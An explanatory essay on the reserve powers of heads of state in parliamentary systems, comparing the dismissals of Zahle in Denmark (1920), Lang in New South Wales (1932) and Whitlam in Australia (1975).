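# Reserve powers of monarchs and governors-general in constitutional crises

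## What are reserve powers, and who holds them?

A reserve power is a legal power that a head of state may use without the advice of ministers, or against it, in exceptional circumstances. The best-known examples are dismissing a prime minister and refusing a request for an election. Reserve powers survive in parliamentary monarchies, chiefly Britain and countries that inherited its system of government. Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Jamaica and several other states share the British monarch, and in each a governor-general represents the monarch and acts as head of state from day to day. Each Australian state has a governor with a similar role.

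Reserve powers are rarely used. The last use in Australian federal politics was in 1975, when Governor-General Sir John Kerr dismissed Gough Whitlam's government. Davidson (2025), in *Uncertainty and the Exercise of Reserve Powers*, dates the previous use to 1909, when Governor-General Lord Dudley refused a prime minister's request for an election. The office of the Governor-General of New Zealand reports that no governor-general there has ever needed to use any of these powers except the power to appoint a prime minister after an election. Anyone trying to define the powers therefore has to rely on a few cases across a century and several countries, and on the ordinary rules to which those cases are exceptions.

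### How a government stands or falls

Voters in a parliamentary system elect a chamber, and the balance of parties in that chamber determines who governs. A government needs confidence, the support of a majority in the elected chamber, and supply, parliament's authorisation to spend money. A party with fewer than half the seats can govern if smaller parties promise it their votes on these two matters. If the chamber passes a motion of no confidence, the prime minister must resign or ask for an election. The same is true if it refuses supply, because the government soon cannot fund the state's work.

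In law, almost everything depends on the head of state, even though the cabinet takes the real decisions. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Cabinet Manual 2023* (2023), New Zealand's official handbook on the subject, describes this gap unusually plainly. The governor-general may legally appoint and dismiss ministers, summon and dissolve parliament, and assent or not assent to bills. The cabinet has no legal power, and the elected House acting alone has very little. So a cabinet decision often has no legal force until someone outside the cabinet has signed it.

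The reason is historical. Bulmer (2017) recounts in *Constitutional Monarchs in Parliamentary Democracies* that in the European monarchies of the 18th and 19th centuries, governing power passed gradually from the ruler to ministers who depended on parliament. This happened through custom, often without changes to the legal texts. Davidson, following the Canadian political scientist Bruce Hicks, adds that politicians of the period agreed on who should control most of the Crown's discretionary powers but could not agree on who should take over the remaining few, so those stayed with the Crown.

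The law states what a head of state can do with reserve powers, and convention governs what the head of state will do. A convention is a political rule that people in office treat as binding although courts do not normally enforce it. In a 1981 judgment summarised in The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Patriation Reference*, the Supreme Court of Canada said that convention and law together make up the whole constitution. If a British prime minister loses a vote of no confidence, for example, convention requires a resignation or an election, but Blackburn (2023) points out in *The Formal Powers of the Royal Head of State* that Britain has no law on the prime minister's tenure that a court could enforce.

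The most important convention is that the head of state must normally follow ministers' advice, which in this setting means a formal recommendation. When New Zealand needs a new governor-general, for instance, its prime minister advises the king whom to appoint, and the king appoints that person. In return, according to the House of Commons Library's *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice* (2023), the minister who gave the advice is responsible to Parliament for what the monarch then does.

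The Australian constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey argues in *The Unrecognised Reserve Powers*, a 2012 public lecture at the High Court of Australia, that monarchs and governors-general must follow advice because the adviser is responsible to an elected chamber. This responsibility also explains when the duty to follow advice might lapse. Suppose a governing party has just replaced its leader, and the ousted prime minister, still in office, asks for an election out of spite. Nobody in parliament supports the request, so on Twomey's account the governor-general may reject it if someone else could form a government with the chamber's support.

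### The acts that need a signature

Four further terms describe the acts over which crises tend to arise.

Dissolution ends a parliament and leads to an election. A prime minister who wants an early election advises the monarch or governor-general to dissolve parliament, and they normally do so. Prorogation ends only a session. Members keep their seats, but parliament cannot meet until the next session opens, and its unfinished business usually lapses. In Britain this is mostly routine, with commissioners acting for the sovereign announcing the prorogation at the end of a session. It becomes contentious when a government uses it to keep parliament from voting.

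Royal assent is the approval that turns a bill into law. A bill that has passed all its readings in New Zealand's House of Representatives has no legal force until the governor-general assents to it.

A countersignature is a minister's signature on a monarch's act, and it makes the minister answerable for that act. Bulmer gives the example of Spain's 1978 constitution, under which the king and a minister both sign, and the minister's signature authorises the act. When the king appoints a prime minister, the president of the Congress of Deputies, the lower house, countersigns instead, so that an outgoing government does not have to authorise its own replacement.

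### The main powers

Lists of reserve powers differ. Twomey reports that most commentators accept only three, which she calls classic: the powers to appoint a prime minister, to dismiss one, and to refuse a dissolution of parliament. In the speech *Our Constitutional Journey*, a former governor-general of New Zealand named four as generally accepted, adding the power to force a dissolution that no minister has requested. Davidson, drawing on Twomey's later work, lists that fourth power as disputed, along with the powers to refuse assent and to summon or prorogue parliament.

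Appointing a prime minister is the only reserve power that holders use regularly. After most elections one leader clearly has enough support in parliament to govern, and the holder has a choice only when no one does. As late as 1931, George V persuaded Ramsay MacDonald, whose Labour government had just broken up, to stay on at the head of a coalition. Hazell and Morris (2017), in *If the Queen Has No Reserve Powers Left, What Is the Modern Monarchy For?*, think the monarch no longer has this discretion in Britain. Parties now elect their own leaders, and under official guidance first drafted for the 2010 election, the parties negotiate and then tell the palace who can command a majority. The Oxford constitutional theorist N. W. Barber is less sure, and writes in *What's The Point of Constitutional Monarchy?* that if the parties fail to produce anyone, the monarch must either pick a candidate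 or appoint somebody to organise the search for one. Blackburn argues that such a deadlock calls for a fresh election, with no appeal to the palace.

Twomey gives two grounds for dismissing a prime minister: refusing to resign after losing the confidence of the lower house, and persisting in serious breaches of the law or the constitution. The second is much harder to apply, because courts normally decide what is lawful. No British monarch has dismissed a prime minister since William IV removed Lord Melbourne in 1834.

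There is fair agreement that a monarch or governor-general can refuse a dissolution when the prime minister has lost the chamber's confidence and a rival could govern. Experts disagree about whether they can refuse a prime minister who still has that confidence. Hazell and Morris, who know of no modern refusal in Britain, write that most experts think the monarch could refuse an untimely request. Blackburn argues that a prime minister with authority to govern has an unrestricted right to an election. The question became moot in Britain when a 2011 statute took the timing of elections away from the monarch, but it arose again when Parliament repealed the statute in 2022.

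Refusing a prorogation raises the same problem more acutely, because a suspended parliament cannot show whether it still supports the government. Twomey cites the Canadian scholar Peter Hogg, who thought a governor-general has no discretion to refuse while the government clearly holds the confidence of the house, but gains it when defeat looks imminent. *Unconstitutional Prorogation of Parliament* makes a similar case for Britain and extends it to a government that seeks prorogation to escape scrutiny.

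The power to refuse assent is the most doubtful reserve power. Queen Anne was the last British monarch to use it, in 1707 by the calendar then in use, when she refused a bill to arm the Scottish militia. She acted on her ministers' advice, so even that case is not a precedent for defying them. Herbert Asquith, prime minister in 1910, called the power "literally as dead as Queen Anne". Barber describes a case that might revive it by accident. Parliament passes a bill against the government's wishes, and the prime minister advises the king to veto it. The king cannot stay neutral, because both signing and refusing take a side. Some lawyers hold that he must follow advice whatever it is. Others hold that the duty to follow advice exists to protect parliament, so he must ignore this advice and sign.

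There is also a disputed general power to act when lawful government has collapsed. In Twomey's mildest example, the president of Dominica, a Caribbean republic, left the country in 1979 without arranging for an acting president, and the Speaker resigned. No one could then lawfully convene or dissolve parliament, so the politicians had to step outside the constitution to put a government back in place. Lawyers defend such steps by the doctrine of necessity, the argument that an otherwise unlawful act is valid because it was needed to preserve the state or restore lawful government. A reserve power makes an act lawful from the start, whereas necessity validates an act that had no lawful basis. Fiji's Court of Appeal treated the two separately after the coup of 2006. It denied that the president had any reserve power to deal with an emergency, but it let him rely on necessity only to appoint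 a caretaker prime minister who could advise an election. Twomey accepts the doctrine on narrow terms and warns that people who seize power by force use it as a "legal fig-leaf".

### Three kinds of holder

A hereditary monarch such as the British king comes to office by birth and holds it for life. Barber compares the position to private property, which the owner keeps until he chooses to give it up. Legislation or public pressure can force a monarch out, as happened to Edward VIII in 1936, but a prime minister has no routine way to do so, which gives the monarch independence. Because the office is inherited, nobody selects a monarch for good judgement in a crisis.

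A governor-general has broadly the same legal powers as the monarch but a quite different claim to them, because the country's own government chooses the person, usually for a limited term. The government can therefore look for someone with relevant skill, and Barber thinks the appointment confers some indirect democratic legitimacy. However, the governor-general depends on the prime minister, who can advise the monarch to appoint a governor-general and also to remove one. Twomey found no instance of the queen refusing such advice.

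Some written constitutions allow the monarch to act only with a countersignature. Bulmer defines discretionary powers, his term for reserve powers, partly by the absence of this requirement, so on paper a king of Spain has almost none. But the requirement only prevents the monarch from acting alone. If a law needs the royal signature as well as the minister's, the monarch can still refuse to sign. Sweden removed that possibility in 1974. Under its new constitution, the government promulgates the laws and the Speaker of parliament nominates the prime minister, and the king does neither.

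These types can overlap. Jamaica, for example, has a governor-general, and its 1962 constitution sets out the governor-general's powers in some detail. How much such rules help has long been disputed.

### The case for and against

Defenders of reserve powers offer two justifications, which people often conflate. The more ambitious one makes the head of state a guardian of the constitution. Davidson, quoting Twomey, calls the powers "the last line of defence" against governments that breach fundamental constitutional principles. A guardian may do some good without acting, because a prime minister who knows that dismissal is possible may behave better. Davidson concedes that nobody knows how large this effect is, and it seems hard to measure. Barber is less enthusiastic about the same mechanism. If ministers adjust their conduct to what the monarch might do, the monarch has some power over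 ordinary politics too, and also decides when matters have become exceptional.

The more modest justification is that the powers return a decision to parliament or to the voters. *Our Constitutional Journey* describes them as a means of restoring democratic order when there are no responsible ministers to give advice. On this view, the holder does not have to judge who ought to govern, only to recognise that the normal process has stalled and let parliament or the voters decide. This seems the better argument, since it relies less on one unelected person's judgment. But the holder still influences the result of an election by choosing when it is held and who governs in the meantime. A prime minister who still commands the elected chamber can also fairly reply that the voters have already decided.

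Blackburn states the democratic objection to both justifications most fully. He thinks a hereditary monarchy is defensible in a democracy only if the monarch has no political power, because political power requires consent. In his view, making an exception for "wholly exceptional circumstances" lets an unaccountable individual decide what counts as exceptional, and tempts politicians to break off negotiations and appeal to the palace. He would drop the term "reserve powers" in Britain and speak of formal or ceremonial powers instead.

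Blackburn still accepts that the monarch has the power to dismiss a prime minister. If a prime minister loses an election or a confidence vote and refuses to resign, he writes, the monarch must dismiss them, since the law provides no other remedy. He calls this a duty that leaves no room for personal discretion. He is surely right where the opposition has just won an overall majority, because the result is clear. In less clear cases, somebody has to judge whether the duty applies. His argument is therefore a strong objection to giving the monarch wide discretion, but a much weaker one to the existence of the power. It also does not apply directly to governors-general. Blackburn accepts that a head of state whom a country selects on merit for a fixed term may legitimately exercise some independent judgement.

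It is uncertain whether a head of state would dare to dismiss a prime minister. The historian Catherine Haddon considered the question when reports suggested that Boris Johnson might refuse to resign after losing a confidence vote. Haddon (2019) saw a contradiction in the constitution, because the head of state needs the power of dismissal but can hardly use it without becoming a political figure. Blackburn expects that a monarch who used the prerogative against one of the two main parties would risk forced abdication or a republic. The only British precedent from the last two centuries is the dismissal of 1834, which people came to regard as having undermined the sovereign, according to the government's *Cabinet Manual*, quoted by Hazell and Morris.

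## Why did dismissing a government fail in Denmark in 1920 and succeed in New South Wales in 1932?

King Christian X of Denmark dismissed his prime minister, Carl Theodor Zahle, in March 1920. Sir Philip Game, governor of the Australian state of New South Wales, dismissed the state's premier, Jack Lang, in May 1932. Both governments had a majority in the lower chamber when they were dismissed, and both lost the election that followed. But the king had to drop his chosen replacement within a week, and no Danish monarch has tried anything similar since, whereas Game's decision stood and became a precedent.

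### Christian X and the border

Denmark's 1915 constitution let the king appoint and dismiss ministers, with a minister's countersignature, and did not mention parliamentary majorities. Kaarsted (1968), in *Påskekrisen 1920*, dates the convention that a government needs the support of the Folketing, then the lower house, only to 1901. Christian X himself had strengthened the convention in March 1919, when he declared that he would not appoint a government unacceptable to the Folketing's majority. Zahle had a thin majority, with his Radical party and its Social Democratic allies holding 72 of the 140 seats.

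The king and his ministers disagreed about Schleswig, a duchy that Denmark had lost in the war of 1864. After Germany's defeat in 1918, the peace treaty provided for votes in two zones there, and an international commission would then recommend a border. The northern zone voted 75 per cent for Denmark on 10 February 1920. The second zone, which included the town of Flensburg, voted 80 per cent for Germany on 14 March. Zahle's government wanted only the northern zone, because it feared that a large German minority inside Denmark would cause trouble once Germany recovered. Danish nationalists wanted Flensburg regardless of the result.

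The king sympathised with the nationalists. Jespersen's *Christian X og Sønderjylland* shows from the king's diaries that he wanted all of Schleswig back, partly to repair what he felt was a stain on his family's honour, since Denmark had lost it during his grandfather's reign. On 10 March he told Zahle that the country needed an election. Zahle replied that he answered to parliament, not to a crowd of demonstrators. In Jespersen's view, the dismissal 19 days later was a last desperate attempt to move the commission towards a more southerly border.

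The king was also under pressure from people with no official role in the matter. A secret group around Lieutenant Colonel Erik With, a former head of military intelligence, had lined up a lawyer, Otto Liebe, to lead a caretaker cabinet. Paul Claudel, the French member of the border commission, urged the group to get the government replaced before the commission decided. Kaarsted found that Schleswig was only one of their grievances. Many of Zahle's opponents also disliked his planned economy and pacifism, and Liebe cared more about the economy than the border.

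Their chance came on 27 March, just as parliament rose for Easter. The two main opposition parties, the agrarian liberals of Venstre and the Conservatives, passed resolutions demanding an election. Two dissidents from the government's side seemed likely to support them, which would have split the Folketing 70 to 70. The king concluded that Zahle had lost his majority and that the promise of 1919 no longer applied. But nobody had held a vote, and one Conservative disagreed with his party's resolution. Zahle still led by at least 71 to 69, by Kaarsted's count. H. N. Andersen, a powerful businessman and longtime adviser who had until then restrained the king, now told him to intervene.

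### A day without a government

On the morning of 29 March the king met Zahle for 45 minutes and asked him to resign. Zahle refused, and remarked that dismissal was a prerogative of the Crown. The king then dismissed him. The British envoy suspected that Zahle had provoked the king to help his party at the next election, but Kaarsted thinks it more likely that Zahle lost his composure.

The king had no replacement ready because Liebe had not yet assembled a cabinet. Zahle's ministers refused to stay on until someone else could take over, so Denmark had no working government for about 24 hours. The only ministers available to countersign the dismissal were the ones the king was removing. Liebe countersigned both Zahle's dismissal and his own appointment on the afternoon of 30 March.

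Each side blamed the other for the gap. Emil Harboe, a Conservative member of the Folketing and a lawyer, argued that the dismissal could not take effect without a countersignature, so Zahle's ministers were still in office and had abandoned their posts. The Social Democrat Vilhelm Rasmussen argued that the king had acted as an absolute ruler, with no minister to take responsibility. On either view, the king could not lawfully complete the dismissal alone.

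The gap also left the king without a minister to support him when Social Democratic and trade union leaders came to the palace late on 29 March. They demanded that he reinstate Zahle and recall parliament, or face a general strike. Liebe was in the palace, but he was still a private citizen. The king's private secretary, fearing for the throne, advised him to give in. The king refused, saying that if he yielded he might as well pack up.

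On 30 March the new cabinet declared that the Folketing no longer reflected the will of the people. This fitted badly with the claim that Zahle had lost his majority there, which a vote could have tested. The new argument made his majority irrelevant, although the king had promised in 1919 to respect it. Liebe then made matters worse by saying that he would not resign if the Folketing voted against him. The vote never took place because the Speaker, who was under the influence of Venstre's leader, J. C. Christensen, refused to summon the chamber.

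The unions' threat was credible because a large labour dispute was about to break out anyway. Employers wanted lower wages and had announced a lockout on 27 March. On 31 March the trade union congress called a general strike to begin on 5 April. The Social Democratic leader, Thorvald Stauning, seems to have wanted to threaten a strike more than to hold one, since the delay left time to negotiate and the plan exempted police and workers in water, gas and electricity. The Global Nonviolent Action Database records that many workers opposed a general strike.

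Copenhagen's city councillors then marched to the palace to ask for a different caretaker government. *Easter crisis*, an account by the Danish workers' museum (Arbejdermuseet), describes demonstrators outside shouting "Republic" and "Down with Christian". Christensen and Liebe wanted to fight the strike, and Liebe's defence minister was prepared to use troops, but the king was badly shaken. On the evening of 3 April he called in politicians from the four largest parties, and the next morning he dismissed Liebe. M. P. Friis, a senior official, took over on terms the parties had agreed: a new election law, an election that month and no general strike. Under pressure from the king, the employers also gave way in the wage dispute.

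### What the king lost

The king did get his election, and the result suggests he had judged the voters fairly well. On 26 April the Radicals fell from 33 seats to 17. The Social Democrats gained three, leaving the two parties with 59 seats, down from 72. Venstre formed the next government. Kaarsted thinks the Radicals had probably lost public support by Easter, although this cannot be proved.

But Christian X did not get Flensburg, because the final border followed Zahle's policy. He also lost the freedom to dismiss a government in this way again. Kongehuset's *The Story of King Christian X*, the royal house's own account, acknowledges that he had difficulty accepting parliamentary practice early in his reign. According to Jespersen, he learned from the crisis and then carefully avoided direct political interference. When Stauning became prime minister in 1924, he indicated to the Folketing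 that the king had promised not to dismiss a majority government.

Lawyers never agreed on whether the dismissal was unconstitutional. Kaarsted reports that the constitutional expert Poul Andersen found the question uncertain, since Danish practice had not yet settled what a king could do when he doubted that the Folketing still represented the voters. The 1953 constitution answered most of this question by ruling out the methods that the king and Liebe had used. Section 15 lets a majority of the Folketing bring down a government and requires an outgoing cabinet to stay on until a new one takes office. Section 32 prevents a new government from dissolving the Folketing before appearing there, as Liebe had intended to do. Section 39 requires the Speaker to convene the Folketing if the prime minister or two-fifths of the members demand it.

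These rules make it pointless for the king to dismiss a prime minister, though none of them explicitly forbids it. The majority that had supported the old government could remove its replacement at once.

### Game and the circular

Lang's Labor party won 55 of the 90 seats in the New South Wales lower house in 1930, early in the Depression. The Museum of Australian Democracy's *When Jack Lang was dismissed as Premier of New South Wales* (2016) describes his plan to stop paying foreign debts, expand government credit and abandon the gold standard. The banks, the other states and the federal government all opposed the plan.

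Lang's government stopped paying interest to its overseas creditors. The Commonwealth covered the payments and passed laws that let it recover the money by taking the state's revenue at source. Australia's High Court upheld the main enforcement law in April 1932.

Lang responded by trying to keep the money out of the Commonwealth's reach. *Notice of Dismissal* (1932), published in New Zealand's Evening Star, reproduces the instructions to officials and the letters between Lang and Game. Under a Treasury circular of 12 April, departments were to stop paying by cheque, collect revenue in cash where they could, and under no circumstances put it in a bank. They were to deliver it directly to the Treasury, by rail if necessary. A second circular, dated 10 May, confirmed the policy and gave the cabinet's reasons, which were that any civilised community first pays the people who collect its revenue,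 and that making them work for the Commonwealth without pay would amount to slavery.

Game asked for a copy of the circular on 12 May. After reading it, he wrote to Lang that it directed public servants to break federal law, and that he could not allow the Crown to be put in that position. He asked Lang either to prove that the circular was lawful or to withdraw it, and to answer by 11 the next morning. Lang, who received the letter at six in the evening, complained about the deadline and replied that the circular "cannot possibly be withdrawn".

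Lang and Game met at 3 p.m. on Friday 13 May. Lang asked Game to put his views in writing, and Game did. He noted that Lang had neither admitted nor denied breaking the law, and had argued only that the state must keep essential services running. Game said it was not his place to decide whether this justified the breach, but that if ministers could not run the services lawfully, he had to look for others who could. He told Lang that the ministers had a duty to resign and that the matter could not wait over the weekend. Lang refused to resign, and Game dismissed him the same day.

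Game appointed Bertram Stevens, who led the main opposition party, and Stevens called an election for 11 June. Lang's party won 40 per cent of the vote, more than any other party, but fell from 55 seats to 24. Stevens's United Australia Party won 41 seats and its Country Party allies won 23, which gave them a comfortable majority.

### Governor or court?

Game justified the dismissal entirely by illegality, the second of Twomey's two grounds. Lang plainly still had the confidence of the lower house, and Game did not claim otherwise. He reasoned that ministers act in the Crown's name, so when they order officials to break the law they make the Crown a party to the offence, and that a governor who keeps them in office after they have refused to stop becomes responsible too.

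Some lawyers objected at once. Piddington, the Sydney judge who presided over the state's Industrial Commission, resigned in protest, complaining of the governor's "unconstitutional action" (*Dismissal of Mr Lang*). In London, the acting prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, told the House of Commons that he thought the action "quite constitutional", but he gave no reasons (*Mr Lang's Dismissal*, Waikato Times, 1932).

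H. V. Evatt, a High Court judge, made the more careful criticism four years later in his book *The King and His Dominion Governors*. According to the newspaper report *Dismissal of Lang*, he thought a governor could hardly justify dismissing ministers merely by saying they had broken the law, if a competent court could decide the point. He wanted known and positive principles to govern the reserve powers.

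This objection is serious because a court hears both sides and gives reasons, and the losing side can usually appeal. A court can also choose a remedy that fits the breach, such as an order to withdraw the circular. A governor who acts before a court rules decides alone whether the government broke the law, then imposes the heaviest political penalty, dismissal. Governments lose court cases fairly often, and nobody expects them to leave office when they do. If any breach of the law justified dismissal, a governor could remove almost any government by choosing which breach to act on.

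Game had some answers. The High Court had already upheld the enforcement law, and Lang offered no legal defence of the circular in his letters. Officials were still following the instruction every day, and it was meant to make the law unenforceable. If a court order had come weeks later, the money might already have been gone, or Lang might have ignored the order.

But the High Court had ruled on the law, not on the circular, which the cabinet had approved only on 9 May. The Commonwealth, which had made the law, could have asked a court to stop the practice. Game did not explain in his letters why he could not wait a weekend, and Lang's silence about the law was not an admission that he was breaking it. The case for dismissing Lang would have been very strong if he had defied a court ruling against him, and strong if no court could have acted in time. Game dismissed him before anyone knew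 whether he would defy a court or whether one could act in time, so Game's legal case seems weaker than its later reputation suggests.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Denmark, 1920 | New South Wales, 1932 |
|---|---|---|
| Ground claimed | The Folketing no longer reflected the will of the voters | Ministers had ordered officials to break federal law |
| Warning given | Repeated calls for an election, then a request to resign at the audience that ended in dismissal | A written demand with a deadline, a meeting, then a written request to resign |
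| Majority in the lower house | 72 of 140 seats, or at least 71 to 69 by Kaarsted's later count | 55 of 90 seats at the previous election |
| Public reaction | A general strike call, crowds at the palace, shouts for a republic | Protest, including a judge's resignation, but no retreat by Game |
| Voters' verdict | The two governing parties fell to 59 seats | Lang's party fell to 24 seats |

Parliamentary support does not explain the difference. Lang's majority was much safer than Zahle's, so by that measure Game's decision was harder to defend. Election results do not explain it either, because voters turned against both governments.

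The timing of the election matters more. In New South Wales, the premier Game had appointed was still in office on election day, and he won. People could read the result as approval of the dismissal, even though an election also decides many other things. Danes voted after the king had abandoned Liebe, under a caretaker whom the parties had accepted. Voters could punish Zahle, but they could hardly rescue a decision that the king had given up.

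Christian X retreated because he faced organised resistance before any votes were cast. Zahle's allies included a labour movement that could threaten to stop much of the country's work, and a major industrial dispute was already close. Lang's supporters did not put Game under comparable pressure, and the New Guard, a right-wing paramilitary movement suspected of planning a coup against Lang, had no reason to resist his removal. With calmer labour relations, Christian X might have kept Liebe for another three weeks and cited the election result as vindication.

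Other parties would have found it difficult to accept Christian X's rule, which let a king dismiss a government when he judged that it had lost public support. Governments often become unpopular between elections, and Kaarsted points out that no sure test can show when one has lost that support, so a king could use the rule in the middle of almost any term. Christian X also had a political aim in the dismissal, since he had argued for a different border for more than a year. The men who pressed him to act had planned the new cabinet in secret. To the Social Democrats he looked like the leader of their opponents, and after 1920 they were a growing party that any king would have to work with.

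Game's ground for dismissal was open to dispute, but it was narrower than the king's. Few governments order their officials to defy a law that the highest court has just upheld, so a later premier could accept the precedent without feeling much threatened. Game had also stated his reason before he acted, in letters that became public within weeks. Readers could compare the circular with his description of it and see that Lang had refused to withdraw it. Game gave Lang less than a day to reply, but Lang knew exactly what he had to do to stay in office. Zahle, by contrast, knew that the king wanted an election but learned only at the final audience that he would be dismissed if he refused.

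The two dismissals had different lasting effects because the losing sides responded differently. Danish politicians obtained a promise from the king and later changed the constitution. In Australia, Evatt's call for fixed principles produced no binding rules, and Kerr drew on Game's decision as a precedent in 1975.

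## Why was Australia's government dismissed in 1975, and was it justified?

In November 1975 Gough Whitlam's Labor government had a majority in Australia's House of Representatives, but the opposition controlled the Senate and would not pass the budget. Whitlam refused to call an election for the House. On 11 November the governor-general, Sir John Kerr, dismissed him and appointed the opposition leader, Malcolm Fraser, who got the budget passed within hours and then advised an election. The text of the Constitution gave Kerr the power to do this. Australians still argue about whether he should have used it, and especially about when and how he did.

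### Two chambers and one budget

Australia's founders combined two systems that do not fit together well. They took responsible government, the system in which ministers hold office for as long as the lower house supports them, from Britain. They also adopted a strong upper house, with the same number of seats for every state, from federations such as the United States. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Disagreements between the Houses*, a chapter of the lower house's official guide to procedure, several founders predicted in the 1890s that either responsible government would kill the federation or the reverse.

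Four sections of the Constitution mattered in 1975. Under section 53, the Senate cannot introduce or amend the bills that fund the government's ordinary yearly work, but otherwise it has the same power over bills as the House, which seems to include the power to reject them. Section 57 allows the governor-general to break a deadlock by dissolving both chambers at once, known as a double dissolution, if the Senate twice rejects or fails to pass a bill, with at least three months between the two attempts. This process is far too slow for a budget. Section 61 gives the monarch executive power, which the governor-general exercises, and under section 64 ministers hold office during the governor-general's "pleasure". The Constitution does not mention the prime minister, the cabinet or the rule that a government needs the confidence of the House, all of which the founders left to convention.

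### The deadlock

Labor won office in December 1972 without a majority in the Senate. In April 1974 the opposition threatened to hold up money bills there, so Whitlam asked for a double dissolution. He won the election, but Labor and the opposition Liberal-Country coalition each won 29 of the 60 Senate seats. Kerr, whom Whitlam had nominated, became governor-general that July.

Two vacancies then shifted the Senate against the government. When a senator left early, the state's parliament chose a replacement, and since 1949 it had always chosen someone from the same party. In February 1975 a Labor senator moved to the High Court, and New South Wales replaced him with an independent. Later that year another Labor senator died, and Queensland chose a Labor member who was a committed opponent of Whitlam. *Australian Constitutional Convulsions of 1975*, a 1979 article in the Malaya Law Review,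 notes the irony that Kerr later relied on the Senate's standing as an elected chamber, although two unelected members had changed the balance of power there.

Fraser justified his campaign mainly by citing the "loans affair". Ministers had tried to borrow US$4 billion abroad through dubious intermediaries, without the approval of the council that oversaw government borrowing.

The House passed the two main budget bills on 8 October. On 16 October the Senate resolved to take them no further until the government agreed to "submit itself to the judgment of the people". No Senate had failed to pass the annual budget bills before. *Australian Constitutional Convulsions of 1975* says the opposition deferred the bills rather than rejecting them because some of its senators would vote only for deferral. Because the bills were deferred, the Senate could still pass them at any time.

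Neither side gave way for nearly four weeks. The House passed similar bills on 22 October, and the Senate deferred those too, and then a third set. On 29 October the House defeated a motion of no confidence in the government. Whitlam insisted that only the House could make or unmake a government. He had taken a different position as opposition leader in 1970. Parliament of Australia's *The crisis of 1974-75*, by the political scientist Stanley Bach, recounts that he promised then to vote against that year's budget in both chambers to destroy the government.

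By early November, the interim money that Parliament had voted for the first five months of the financial year seemed likely to run out before 30 November. Whitlam decided to ask for a half-Senate election, which was due by the middle of 1976 in any case.

### 11 November

The times below come mainly from *Disagreements between the Houses*, the Parliament of Australia's *Votes and Proceedings* (1975), Kerr's letter of dismissal in the National Archives of Australia, and a newspaper report from the next day in the online archive Trove.

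| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11.45 am | The House meets and begins to debate Fraser's motion to censure the government. |
| 1.00 pm | Whitlam is at Government House to propose a half-Senate election. Kerr hands him a letter of dismissal. |
| After 1.00 pm | Kerr swears in Fraser, who promises to obtain supply, advise a double dissolution and start no new policies. |
| Shortly before 2.30 pm | The Senate passes the budget bills without debate. |
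| 2.34 pm | Fraser tells the House that he is prime minister. |
| By 3.15 pm | The House votes 64 to 54 that it has no confidence in Fraser, and asks the Speaker to advise Kerr to send for Whitlam. The Speaker suspends the sitting and asks to see Kerr, but gets an appointment only for 4.45 pm. |
| 4.30 pm | Kerr dissolves both chambers. |
| 4.45 pm | Kerr's official secretary reads the proclamation on the steps of Parliament House. |

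Kerr's plan depended on the Senate passing the budget that afternoon. If he had dissolved Parliament without supply, he would have caused the financial crisis he wanted to prevent. Twomey (2016), in *Parliament, the Executive and Vice-Regal Reserve Powers*, points out that Labor could have delayed the bills in the Senate, just as the opposition had done. The House could then have kept sitting and forced Kerr to respond to its vote. But Whitlam went home to lunch without telling his senators that he was no longer prime minister, and they let through the bills they had been trying to pass for weeks. Twomey thinks that neither Whitlam nor Kerr had properly thought through the parliamentary side. The plan could easily have ended with Whitlam returning to office and Kerr being removed.

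Fraser obtained the double-dissolution election by citing 21 Labor bills that his own side had blocked twice in the Senate. The budget bills could not be the formal ground because they had not met the timetable in section 57.

Some writers have alleged that the CIA, worried about American intelligence facilities in Australia, helped bring about the dismissal. No published evidence establishes that the agency influenced Kerr's decision, and the deadlock is enough to explain it.

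### Kerr's argument

Kerr released a statement of his reasons the same day, and the National Archives of Australia reproduces it in full. Its argument has five steps:

1. The Senate has the constitutional power to refuse or defer supply.
2. A prime minister who cannot obtain supply must resign or advise a general election, whichever chamber has refused it.
3. Whitlam could not obtain supply, and no compromise was likely.
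4. Whitlam would neither resign nor advise a general election.
5. When a prime minister refuses to do either, the governor-general has the authority and the duty to dismiss him, and to appoint a caretaker who can obtain supply and will advise an election.

If all five are true, Kerr had to dismiss Whitlam. They are not equally secure.

The safest part of the case for the dismissal is that the Senate had the legal power to reject the budget. Sir Richard Eggleston, a former judge, argued that the founders had removed this power, because an early draft of section 53 let the Senate "affirm or reject" money bills and the final version did not. But the final version gives the Senate equal power with the House except where the section limits it, and nothing in the section takes away the power to reject. The legal scholars Colin Howard and Cheryl Saunders had a better objection. They argued that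 the founders cannot have meant the Senate to create a budget deadlock, since section 57 cannot resolve one in time. They called it "intellectually dishonest" to read section 53 literally and then set section 57 aside as too slow. Their objection exposes an inconsistency in Kerr's reading, but it is a weak reason to deny a power that the text seems to grant and that the founders debated at length without reaching agreement.

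### Did Whitlam have to resign or call an election?

The second step is much easier to challenge. In Britain, a government that cannot get money from the House of Commons must go, because the refusal shows that the Commons no longer supports it. Kerr applied the same rule to a refusal by the Senate, which does not show that the government has lost the support of the House of Representatives. The journalist and historian Paul Kelly, whom Bach quotes, accepts that a government cannot stay in office once its money has run out. But he denies that a Senate motion to defer supply is a loss of confidence, and complains that Kerr constructed "a constitutional theory from a legal power".

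Whitlam also had some precedent for staying in office without supply. In the 1860s and again in the 1870s, the upper house of the colony of Victoria refused supply to governments with a majority in the lower house. As *Australian Constitutional Convulsions of 1975* relates, both governments stayed in office and the upper house gave way after six or seven months. The first government then won an election with an increased majority. A government could therefore hold out, but the consequences were severe. Public works stopped, businesses suffered, and officials worked without pay or lost their jobs. London also dismissed the governor who had supported the first government.

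In *The 1975 crisis, a republic and Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor* (Open Forum, 2025), the constitutional lawyer Bede Harris makes a good argument for Kerr. He argues that a House majority entitles a government to hold office because it normally enables the government to govern. A government without money cannot govern, so it loses that entitlement. On this view, the dismissal was lawful and arguably consistent with convention. The argument seems right once the money has run out, because voters expect a government to pay the public service, but it is less convincing while the government can still pay its bills.

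### Was the money about to run out?

On 11 November the government had enough money for another two to three weeks. *Australian Constitutional Convulsions of 1975* calls this the strongest argument against Kerr, because the Senate had not rejected the budget and could have passed it before 30 November. Some opposition senators had already balked at rejecting it outright. More pressure might have split the opposition senators or persuaded Whitlam to call an election after all.

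Kerr disagreed, and he had talked to both sides. In *Letter from Sir John Kerr dated 20th November 1975*, Kerr (1975) describes two "stubborn and proud men" on a collision course, and he feared chaos if neither gave way. He also had reasons not to wait. Australians voted 32 days after the dissolution, so if he had waited until 30 November, an election after the same interval would have fallen on New Year's Day. Waiting until the last moment would also have been risky, because the new government needed the Senate to act before the money ran out.

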